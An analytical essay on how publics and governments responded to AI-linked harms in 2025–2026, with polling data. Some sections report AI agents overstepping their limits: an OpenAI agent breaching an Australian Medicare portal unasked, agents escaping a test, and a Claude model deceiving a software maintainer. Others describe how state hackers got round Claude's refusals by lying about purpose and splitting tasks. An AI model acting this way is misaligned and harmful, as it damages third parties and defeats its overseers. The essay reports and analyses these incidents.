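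OpenAI tried to keep the logs sealed, citing Canadian privacy law, the continuing police investigation and an American law on the privacy of electronic messages. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that, according to British Columbia's attorney general, the company had refused to give them to the province. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives and some other narrow redactions. Corley noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the American law covered ChatGPT. She said "a central issue" in the cases was how the chatbot replied to a troubled user who had identified herself as a minor.

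There were decent reasons for caution about releasing the logs, since they contain a teenager's private thoughts and might inspire imitators. But people tend to distrust a company that withholds evidence about its own conduct, as they did the operator of Three Mile Island. Each dispute over disclosure has also put the shooting back in the news, as the lawsuits did for NotPetya. The shooting is likely to interest many more people than NotPetya did, because children were murdered and there are new conversations to quote.

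This way of keeping concern alive depends on the company having the record. Someone who downloads an AI model and runs it on a home computer leaves no log with the maker, so no employee could have read the conversations and kept quiet. After an attack planned with such a model, people would have less reason to accuse the maker of keeping quiet, but they might ask why anyone had released the model without a way to monitor its use.

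### What Canada did and what Canadians wanted

Canada's government was planning an online safety law before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. An earlier bill had failed, and the AI minister had said in 2025 that he would put less emphasis on regulation. After the shooting, the government reconvened a panel of experts, partly to advise on whether the new bill should cover chatbots, according to The Logic. Ministers introduced Bill C-34 in June 2026 and included chatbots in it. The shooting therefore probably influenced the bill's scope more than the decision to have one.

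The bill would give the companies behind chatbots a duty to act responsibly. The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026) reports that the companies would have to lower the risk of harmful content and have crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. Much of the bill's effect would depend on details not yet settled. The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

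Most of the debate has been about children and social media. The bill would ban social media accounts for under-16s until a new regulator approves a platform's safety plan. According to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), the minister responsible, Marc Miller, defended the bill in late 2026 by citing Tumbler Ridge as an example of the consequences of online hate. The main complaint about that shooting was that a company had not called the police, but Miller used it to argue for a much broader law. In early December the bill was still in committee, with amendments due in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can probably pass some version.

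Canada had no regulator with authority over chatbots, so it could not act as quickly as the FDA did after the Tylenol murders. OpenAI made its promises within three weeks, but it can withdraw them at any time unless a law or a court settlement makes them binding.

Polls do not show that the shooting increased Canadians' support for regulating AI in general. In August 2025 the polling firm Leger found that 85% thought governments should regulate AI, and 57% strongly agreed, according to CTV News. In May 2026, three months after the shooting, Angus Reid Institute's *Canadians call for heavy AI regulation* (2026) put the share who wanted heavy regulation at 68%. The lower figure isn't evidence of a decline, because Angus Reid asked a harder question, in which respondents had to choose between company self-regulation and heavy regulation "even if it slows development". Support was already so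 high in 2025 that any increase would have been difficult to detect.

People who want regulation may also be worried about something other than violence. In the same Angus Reid poll, 45% expected AI to reduce jobs significantly over the next decade, and only 3% expected a significant increase. About two-thirds opposed a large data centre near their home. And 74% doubted that any government could regulate AI quickly enough to keep up, so some of those who asked for heavy regulation must have doubted that it would work.

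A more specific question shows the influence of the Tumbler Ridge shooting better, though nobody seems to have asked it beforehand. In March 2026 the Angus Reid Institute asked 4,005 Canadians whether the law should make companies such as OpenAI report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal activity. According to its *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026), 32% wanted reports even if the activity was only potentially illegal, 45% only if it was illegal, and 9% wanted no such duty. The 45% may not have realised that their rule might not have required OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar, since writing out violent scenarios is not usually a crime. Age made a large difference, with 46% of women aged 55 and over choosing the broadest duty, compared with 17% of men aged 18 to 34.

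In a survey of The Logic's subscribers, 77% supported requiring chatbot companies to report suspected imminent violence, but nearly all had reservations about trusting those companies with their privacy. Subscribers to a business publication aren't typical Canadians, but this combination of views is plausible, since people can want a company to report a would-be killer and still dislike the monitoring that this requires.

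In a later Leger poll, 69% supported age restrictions on chatbots, almost the same share as for social media. Narcity's *Most want social media, chatbot ban for kids* quotes a Leger executive who named the shooting as one possible reason, along with American verdicts against Meta and Google over harm to children. A comparison with the United States suggests that the shooting was not the main reason people wanted limits on children's use of technology. Angus Reid found that 75% of Canadians and 72% of Americans supported a full social media ban for under-16s, although the shooting had received far more attention in Canada. Neither country's figures measure fear of being attacked by someone who has used a chatbot. Less than a year has passed since the shooting, so it is too early to say whether the concern will last.

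### Sexual images and the ban on the tool

Lawmakers have been more willing to restrict the tool when people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. In January 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced millions of such images of women and children. Hayes, in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, treats this and the Tumbler Ridge shooting as examples of the same problem, in which American companies make safety decisions for Canadians and no Canadian regulator checks them. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the images, but no government blocked ChatGPT after the shooting.

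The European Union has gone furthest by banning "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into nude or sexual ones. The European Commission announced that the ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, had begun to apply on 2 December 2026. The people who make such images act deliberately, as a gunman does, so intent alone cannot explain why blame extended beyond the user to the tool in the case of the images, but mostly to the company's silence in the case of the gunman.

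Part of the explanation is how much of the harm the software does. After using the chatbot, Van Rootselaar still had to get a gun and walk into a school. Someone who uses a nudification app only has to upload a photograph, and the app makes the humiliating image, so people have no later, worse act to concentrate on. The users are also numerous, often anonymous and sometimes children themselves, so prosecuting them one at a time would leave most victims without help.

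These apps also meet the conditions that made handguns in Britain comparatively easy to ban, and they have even fewer lawful uses that anyone would defend. A general image generator is more like a truck, since most people use it for harmless things. Regulators can make its owner block certain images without banning the whole product. An equivalent rule for advice that might help a killer would be harder to write, because hunters, novelists and chemistry students ask many of the same questions.

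Timing also helped, because the Commission had proposed changes to the EU's main AI law in November 2025, two months before the Grok scandal, and lawmakers could add the ban to that proposal. The amendment took effect in July 2026 and the ban less than five months later. Lawmakers acted quickly on this use of AI, but the same amendment postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

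The Take It Down Act, which the US Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Some other governments have first targeted the apps that make such images, but the act does not regulate those apps.

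## State-backed attacks that use AI: rivalry or safety

Most people who misuse a chatbot or an image generator are private citizens whom the police can arrest, but the police can rarely arrest a foreign government's hackers. The public may therefore see an attack by such hackers as part of a contest between countries, and pay less attention to the company whose product they used. An early test of this came on 13 November 2025, when the American company Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-backed group had used its AI model, Claude, to spy.

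### What Anthropic reported and what others doubted

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the main steps and decided what to steal. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the attackers had to check its work.

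China denied involvement. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said he was not familiar with the report but objected to "accusations made without evidence". The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) notes that Anthropic had neither explained how it identified the group nor named any of the targets.

A month later, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that studies Claude's most dangerous abilities, gave Congress some of the reasons for linking the group to China. In a written statement included in the transcript, the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), Graham wrote that the targets matched known Chinese interests and that the group's hidden network pointed to China. The operators also kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for Chinese national holidays. These signs make China a likely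 culprit, though a careful imitator could fake some of them.

Several security researchers doubted the story for other reasons. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, who called it "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont, who complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others check it. Anthropic said it had shared such traces privately with partners. According to CyberScoop, Beaumont also thought attackers could already do all this with existing tools. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, who founded a security company, asked why Claude would obey spies when it so often refused ordinary users. Graham said the attackers had lied to Claude about the purpose of the work and split it into pieces that looked harmless.

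The complaint about evidence was fair, because only Anthropic had the full record. The doubts about what AI could do now look weaker. A year later, Google's threat researchers described an attack by Russian-speaking hackers as the first fully automated one (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*).

### Whom people blamed

| Object of concern | Who raised it | What they wanted |
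|---|---|---|
| China | Representatives Shri Thanedar and Seth Magaziner, and Anthropic | No advanced AI chips for China |
| AI and the companies that make it | Senator Chris Murphy, and Magaziner | Regulation or minimum standards |
| Weak defences | Representative Andrew Garbarino, and Google | More use of AI in cyber defence |
| The US government | Representative Bennie Thompson | Scrutiny of staff cuts at the federal cybersecurity agency |
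| Anthropic's motives | The AI scientist Yann LeCun | No rules that put freely available models at a disadvantage |

Murphy, a Democrat, responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation of AI, which he had already supported before the attack. In June 2025, he called it a "fraud" to claim that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China, and argued that the country needed regulation to win (Axios, 2025). Fear of China can therefore support safety rules as well as faster AI development.

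LeCun, then at Meta, replied that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to scare people into adopting rules that would shut out open models, which anyone can download. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning it wanted to shape the rules for its own benefit. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports both accusations.

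Anthropic did use the attack to argue for rules. Graham asked Congress to give government testing of AI models a legal basis, and recommended "light-touch" transparency standards for the largest developers. But Anthropic argued at least as hard for limits on chip exports. On 2 December 2025 Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic official, told a Senate subcommittee that chips and the tools to make them were the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China caught up. Such limits could also help Anthropic, because Chinese models compete with its own on price. LeCun may therefore have been right to suspect self-interest but wrong to look for it only in safety rules. A commercial interest doesn't make the report false, and Anthropic risked losing customers by admitting that spies had misused its product.

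The House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025). Graham appeared in his place on 17 December. In their invitation, three Republican chairmen presented the case as proof of what foreign enemies could do with American AI "even when providers maintain strong safeguards". Garbarino, one of the three, had already concluded that Americans should use AI in their own defences, according to the committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Google's witness, Royal Hansen, agreed. On this view, AI is also the remedy for attacks that use it, much as more biological research seemed to be the remedy after the anthrax letters.

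The committee treated Anthropic far more gently than Canadian politicians treated OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge. Andy Ogles, the Republican who chaired the hearing, thanked the company for its report. One reason was probably that the culprit was foreign, but Anthropic had also discovered the misuse, stopped it and told the public. Nobody had died, and there was no named victim to complain.

Magaziner, a Democrat, was the least gentle questioner. He described the campaign as an attack "against our country", although Graham's written statement listed the targets as foreign governments and global companies, some of which may have been American. He asked why Trump was letting China buy powerful chips, why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attack, and whether the country needed a baseline of safety standards. Hansen answered the last question by describing a voluntary framework that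 Google had published. In five minutes Magaziner blamed China, the president and, more mildly, the company. He was evidently angry at a foreign enemy, but he still asked about the product.

Others thought foreign rivals were a reason to hurry. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, said that "if we slow down, everyone else is going to keep going", and doubted that Congress could regulate something that moved so fast. Thompson, the Democrat who had written the unfinished law on fertiliser sales, was more worried about the government's own defences. The federal cybersecurity agency had lost hundreds of employees that year, and a law that protects companies when they share information about threats was due to expire within weeks.

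### What followed in Congress and in export policy

The first big US decision after Anthropic's report loosened the limits on what China could buy. In December 2025, less than five weeks after the report, the Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. The H200 is more powerful than Nvidia's H20, which the administration had blocked in April and allowed again in July. If a Chinese attack had led the United States to treat AI mainly as a contest with China, one might have expected tighter limits.

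Graham said this worried Anthropic because, with enough chips, Chinese companies might build models as good at hacking as American ones, and then "we simply won't see the attacks coming". He said the Chinese group had used an American model because American models were better, which let an American company see the attack and stop it. Magaziner asked whether anyone in the room would defend the H200 decision, and nobody did. But Josh Brecheen, a Republican, had pointed out that attackers would find other ways to get this technology whatever American companies did, which is a reason not to expect too much from controls on any one product.

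Critics were still arguing against chip sales in 2026. In April Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs a think tank, urged the House committee on China to "hold the line on export controls", according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China was still buying large numbers of advanced AI chips legally, and was getting around the controls by using chips in other countries through the cloud. The espionage campaign had given supporters of controls a vivid example, but it had not persuaded the White House.

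It is also hard to credit the campaign with new cybersecurity legislation. The House passed two of Ogles's bills in November 2025, including one to set up a task force against Chinese state hackers. But members had introduced both before Anthropic published its report, and the House had passed the task force bill unanimously in the previous Congress. The subject did stay on the agenda, and Ogles's subcommittee held another hearing on AI and cybersecurity in June 2026, with witnesses from Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

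During 2026 the US dispute with China turned increasingly to copying through "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale, and in April the US government made the same accusation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July the US raised the possibility of sanctions over the alleged copying of Claude. China accused the US of "AI hegemonism" and threatened to retaliate, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*.

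In September the FBI and two other US agencies issued a warning that named DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers. The agencies wrote that the copying had gone on "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. China called the claims groundless.

The copying dispute is more comfortable for Anthropic than the espionage case, in which Claude was the tool and people could ask whether its maker had been careless. Here Anthropic is the victim, and Claude is the stolen property. Safety is hardly an issue, except for the argument that a copy may lack the original's safeguards. The same two countries and the same product can therefore raise quite different concerns, depending on what the Chinese side has done.

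Restricting China also raises costs for Americans. In July, dozens of startups wrote to the administration opposing a ban or strict limits on foreign AI models outside government. Many companies prefer Chinese models because they are cheaper, according to AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'*. They are a little like the mining firms that resisted controls on ammonium nitrate, because they need the product that others want to restrict.

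### The Russian campaign of 2026

Anthropic disclosed another state-linked case, with more documented damage, on 10 September 2026. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude at every stage of a spying campaign against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The operator stole email from at least eight organisations, technical secrets from a maker of drone components, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the Russian intelligence hackers who broke into SolarWinds.

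Comparing Russian attacks with Chinese ones is a rough way to test whether the argument for building AI faster depends on the AI race. Russia is an enemy in cyberspace but not a leading competitor in AI, so a Russian attack gives Americans a reason to be angry but not much reason to build AI faster. If the argument depends on the race, we would expect politicians to use it less after Russian attacks than after Chinese ones, but if any foreign enemy is enough, we would expect them to use it about equally after both.

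The news coverage can't settle this, because readers might have come away worried about Russia, China, criminals or Anthropic. Anthropic released a lot at once, and the Reuters headline, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), combined the Russian spies with Chinese companies accused of copying Claude. WDBO noted that the report came out two days after an Anthropic researcher announced he was resigning because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly.

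Attributing an attack to a state may also become harder. Investigators used to treat an attack's sophistication as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic now considers this unreliable, because lone criminals with AI can run campaigns that until recently required a skilled team. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that in November 2026 the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky described AI-powered attacks by hackers they called Chinese-linked. Russian-speaking hackers, like those in Google's case, may have no connection to the Russian state.

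The timing of attribution could matter a great deal for AI companies. After WannaCry, people had months to argue about Microsoft, the NSA and the hospitals before the US government blamed North Korea. In 2025 Anthropic announced the attack and named China in the same report, so as soon as the public knew that Claude had helped spies, it also had a foreign enemy to blame. Anthropic had evidence for its claim, and more of it than Union Carbide ever offered for its theory of sabotage. But a company in this position benefits from naming a culprit quickly, so outsiders have good reason to want the evidence published.

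### Two predictions

One prediction is that an AI attack by a foreign state will turn concern about AI into concern about the rival country. People tend to stop looking for causes once they find a deliberate act, and they find it especially satisfying to blame a hostile government. Angry people also tend to want tough policies against the culprit. The September 11 attacks, for instance, led to two wars but no campaign against airliners. Any proposal to slow AI down would then sound like surrender. In September 2026, for example, Trump announced a new agency called AI Force after industry leaders had spoken of a need to slow development. Opponents of a voluntary slowdown feared that it would help China, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). They could make that argument without a new attack, but one would strengthen it.

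The other prediction is that an attack made with a domestic company's product will expose the company to political and legal scrutiny, whoever the attacker was. Congress can question Anthropic and courts can order it to produce its records, while Americans can't question a Chinese intelligence officer. One of the most capable intelligence services in the world attacked SolarWinds, and the company still spent two years fighting a government lawsuit. People will also ask a company that can detect misuse why it didn't detect it sooner. Anthropic's best argument for keeping China dependent on American models is that it can watch how people use them, but in making that argument Anthropic also admits that it is responsible for watching them.

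So far, the first prediction fits what politicians said somewhat better than the second, but neither fits what they did. The hearing was mostly about China and defending American networks. Yet the Trump administration had just allowed Nvidia to sell China better chips, and Anthropic faced only a few awkward questions. An espionage campaign with unnamed victims is also a weak test of the predictions. Most Americans could not have told that it had happened, and most already saw China as a big threat to the government's computers, so one more Chinese hack was unlikely to change many minds.

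A survey experiment could distinguish between the two predictions more clearly. All participants would read about the same attack, perhaps one that shut down several American hospitals. Researchers would vary whether the culprit was the Chinese state, the Russian state, a criminal gang or unknown, and whether the AI came from an American or a Chinese company. They would ask separately about retaliation, compulsory safety testing, damages from the developer and the pace of AI development. If the first prediction is right, naming China should reduce support for action against an American developer. If support for retaliation rises and support for testing stays the same, people have two concerns at once, as Magaziner did.

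The Canadian poll that found strong support for heavy regulation did not mention China, so some people may have imagined that every country would slow down together. For the question about pace, researchers could ask half the participants whether the United States should slow AI development, and the other half whether it should do so even if China did not. The difference in support would measure how much the rivalry argument matters. If the difference is larger among people who have just read about a Chinese attack than among those who read about one by a criminal gang, the foreign culprit has made people less willing to slow down alone.

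Real attacks could provide better evidence than a survey, especially if investigators took months to name a culprit. Researchers could then compare how often politicians and reporters discussed the AI company's safeguards before and after the government blamed a foreign state. A sharp drop would support the first prediction. Lawsuits by the victims would support the second, particularly if they continued after the government assigned blame.

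## AI agents that did harm unasked, and what the polls of 2026 show

The Chinese hackers who used Claude had to lie to it about the purpose of their work, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps on its own, broke into an Australian government website without anyone asking it to. The break-in was one of a series of incidents involving agents that year. Together, they are the closest AI has come to a major accident. Nobody is known to have died in them, but Three Mile Island was a major accident even though nobody died there.

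### What the agents did

OpenAI had given the agent a harmless job, researching medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes what happened next, based on documents released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The company later found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised.

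Neither the company nor the government noticed the breach at first. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach, it emailed an address that the Australian agency keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there found the message about a day and a half later.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes an incident that summer in which agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and neither company knew at first. The count depends partly on how hard OpenAI looked and what it chose to publish, so a company that has disclosed fewer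 cases may have searched less.

In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model attacked a real software project outside the test and deceived its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

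When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often when told that the target was a real and unrelated person. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often classified such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also more often described the scenario as a test, which may partly explain their better behavior.

### Neither an attack nor an ordinary accident

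The incidents resemble accidents in that no person wanted them to happen, but unlike ordinary accidents, they involved agents pursuing a goal. When the OpenAI agent couldn't get data from one agency, it went to another. A court would have had little trouble calling this deliberate if a human researcher had done it.

The British test looks even worse by human standards. A person who says that an attack would do harm, then carries it out after learning that the victim is real, has a guilty mind in the ordinary sense. It is less clear what the same behavior means in a language model, because what a model writes when asked for its opinion may have little influence on what it does in the middle of a long task. Anthropic nevertheless called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), a phrase most people would use only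 for somebody who knew they were doing wrong.

The Australian government used similar language, saying in a media release that "a rogue AI agent" had "infiltrated" its websites (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). This wording, which would also suit a spy, describes the technology itself as the attacker. Nobody described the reactor at Chernobyl or the trucks in Nice and Berlin that way.

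Seeing an agent's behaviour as deliberate could either lower or raise concern. People might blame the agent, look no further and not hold its maker responsible. But blaming the agent is also a way of blaming the technology, and the same model may be running in thousands of other places. Deleting one agent may therefore not remove the threat the way imprisoning someone who poisoned Tylenol would.

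### When people see intent in a machine

People readily attribute intentions to moving objects. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased each other, fought or hid. The students can't have believed that a triangle has a mind, so people may call an AI agent sly or determined without holding any view about what it is.

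Shank and DeSanti (2018) studied blame more directly in *Attributions of morality and mind to artificial intelligence after real-world moral violations*, using seven real cases, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked almost entirely light-skinned winners. When the description included the bad outcome, participants thought the AI had done more wrong, but they did not think worse of the organisation, the programmers or the users. They also attributed moderate intention to the AI. Participants who thought the AI had more of a mind also judged its actions to be more intentional and more wrong.

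Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, likewise found in three studies that people blamed an AI more when they thought of it as having a humanlike mind. Joo warned that companies could exploit this by using their AI systems as scapegoats.

Other research suggests that people react less strongly when a machine is to blame. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) found that people were less angry about unfair hiring when an algorithm was responsible, because they did not think it was prejudiced. They were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) compared reactions to people and machines in dozens of scenarios and concluded that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by the outcome.

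If that holds for agents, the public should be fairly forgiving of an intrusion that harmed no patients and very unforgiving of one that shut down a hospital, whatever the agent seemed to be trying to do. But most of this research was about software that sorts job applicants or makes a single choice. The agents of 2026 make plans, try again when they fail and explain their actions in fluent English, so people may see far more intent in them.

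Calling the agent "rogue" did not protect OpenAI from criticism in Australia. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, raised the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, described officials as furious about the delay. Albanese considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

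Similarly, people may well call a dangerous dog vicious, but they still want to know who owns it and why the gate was open. OpenAI owned the agent, ran it without the usual safeguards and waited weeks to tell the victim. A politician also gains nothing by being angry with a program. The scapegoat effect that Joo describes may be stronger when the owner is harder to identify, for instance if the agent runs on a model that anyone can download.

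### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

In September, the news about agents coincided with other alarming news about AI. An Anthropic researcher resigned over the dangers of the technology, and Dario Amodei called for the leading American companies to slow down together. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. Several pollsters asked about AI in the following weeks.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so.

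Misuse still worried more people than agents did, even after a summer of agent incidents, but Quinnipiac's question made people choose between the two. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on 18 September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Someone can have that worry and still think a terrorist with a chatbot is the greater danger, and Quinnipiac would have counted that person only among the 52% who chose misuse. The two results are therefore compatible, and Quinnipiac's 33% for agents is a poor estimate of how many people fear them.

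Fear of attackers can also lead to controls on the tool, so the 52% doesn't show that people would blame only the attacker after an attack with AI. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

In a September poll of more than 2,000 adults for Politico, about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and 17% were "almost certain" that it could. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of this danger as a marketing stunt. Kamala Harris's voters were somewhat more likely than Trump's to see at least a moderate chance (70% compared with 60%).

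Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September. They found that 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. They also found that 55% thought slowing AI development was a good thing, while 13% thought it was a bad thing.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Of those polled, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

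The Reuters/Ipsos poll produced an even clearer result on rivalry, with 73% saying it mattered more to develop AI safely and 23% choosing to keep a lead over other countries. Those answers show that the argument for racing China was not very popular at a time when most of the frightening news about AI had no foreign culprit. They don't settle whether an attack by China would change people's minds.

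### How much of the concern was new

Many of these figures were about as high before the public heard about the Medicare breach, so the breach alone may not explain them. In August 2023, 76% of 1,001 registered voters said that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, according to The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI*. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who held that view at 63% in February 2026, and YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. Support for a pause also predated news of the breach. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers could prove their systems safe.

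| Question | Earlier | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 | 53% |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% in August 2026 | 39% |
| AI is moving too fast (Pew, YouGov, then AP-NORC) | 63% in February 2026, 71% in May | 64% |
| AI could threaten human existence or survival (The Hill, then Quinnipiac) | 76% of voters in August 2023 | 73% |
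| Development should pause (Future of Life Institute, then Politico) | Just under two-thirds in October 2025 | 48% |

Only the first two rows come from pollsters who repeated their own question. In the other rows, the wording differs between polls. A pause "until safety is proven" attracts more people than a pause with no stated end, so the drop in the last row doesn't show that support fell.

Answers to the two repeated questions changed little. Quinnipiac described its result as "little changed" since March. The Reuters/Ipsos figure reached its highest level since the question was first asked in March, but it rose only three points. Each poll had a margin of error of three points, so a difference of up to about four points could be chance.

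Quinnipiac's bigger change came before the Medicare breach. Trend figures in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) show that the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026. Gallup found that the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Semafor reported that result in July, two months before OpenAI told Australia about the breach, and noted that nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Worry about jobs may therefore have contributed more to negative views of AI than anything an agent did.

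The longest series, from Pew Research Center (2026), supports the same conclusion. Pew has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The share who were more concerned jumped from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was 52% again in late June 2026. The jump came in the months after ChatGPT appeared, when prominent researchers began to warn in public that AI might cause human extinction. Neither an attack nor an accident set off the increase, which has lasted for three years. Americans' concern about AI had therefore already met the standard for lasting concern, a year or more, before the agent incidents.

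There is some evidence that concern about AI has risen recently. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a rise based on a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September. In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Questions about strong feelings may pick up changes that broader questions miss, because people who were already worried can become very worried without changing the total number of worried people.

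Anger may have grown more than worry. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reported that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. If Lerner and colleagues are right about anger, this increase should strengthen demand for tough policies more than it raises people's estimates of the danger. The August poll, too, came too early for the Medicare breach to explain the change, though some people may have heard about other agent incidents by then.

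Even a clear rise in concern in September would have been hard to attribute to the agent incidents alone, because AI companies' calls for slower development reached the public within a few weeks of them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about those calls. The AP-NORC interviews ended on 28 September, so these polls also can't show how people reacted to anything governments did later, or whether the agent incidents will still worry anyone in a year.

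### How governments responded

Australia went furthest. Its government set up a taskforce and ordered a "rapid review", and on 10 November Albanese published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that the country would also create an AI safety regulator. The government wants it to be able to impose significant penalties.

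Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) said that reporting would be compulsory, but the recommendation is only that the government "consider" it, and the law is not due until 2027. Information Age's account of the released documents suggests that the breach gave the government another argument for a law it already had in mind, much as the Tumbler Ridge shooting did in Canada. The government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't tell how far the review blamed the agency that ran the vulnerable portal.

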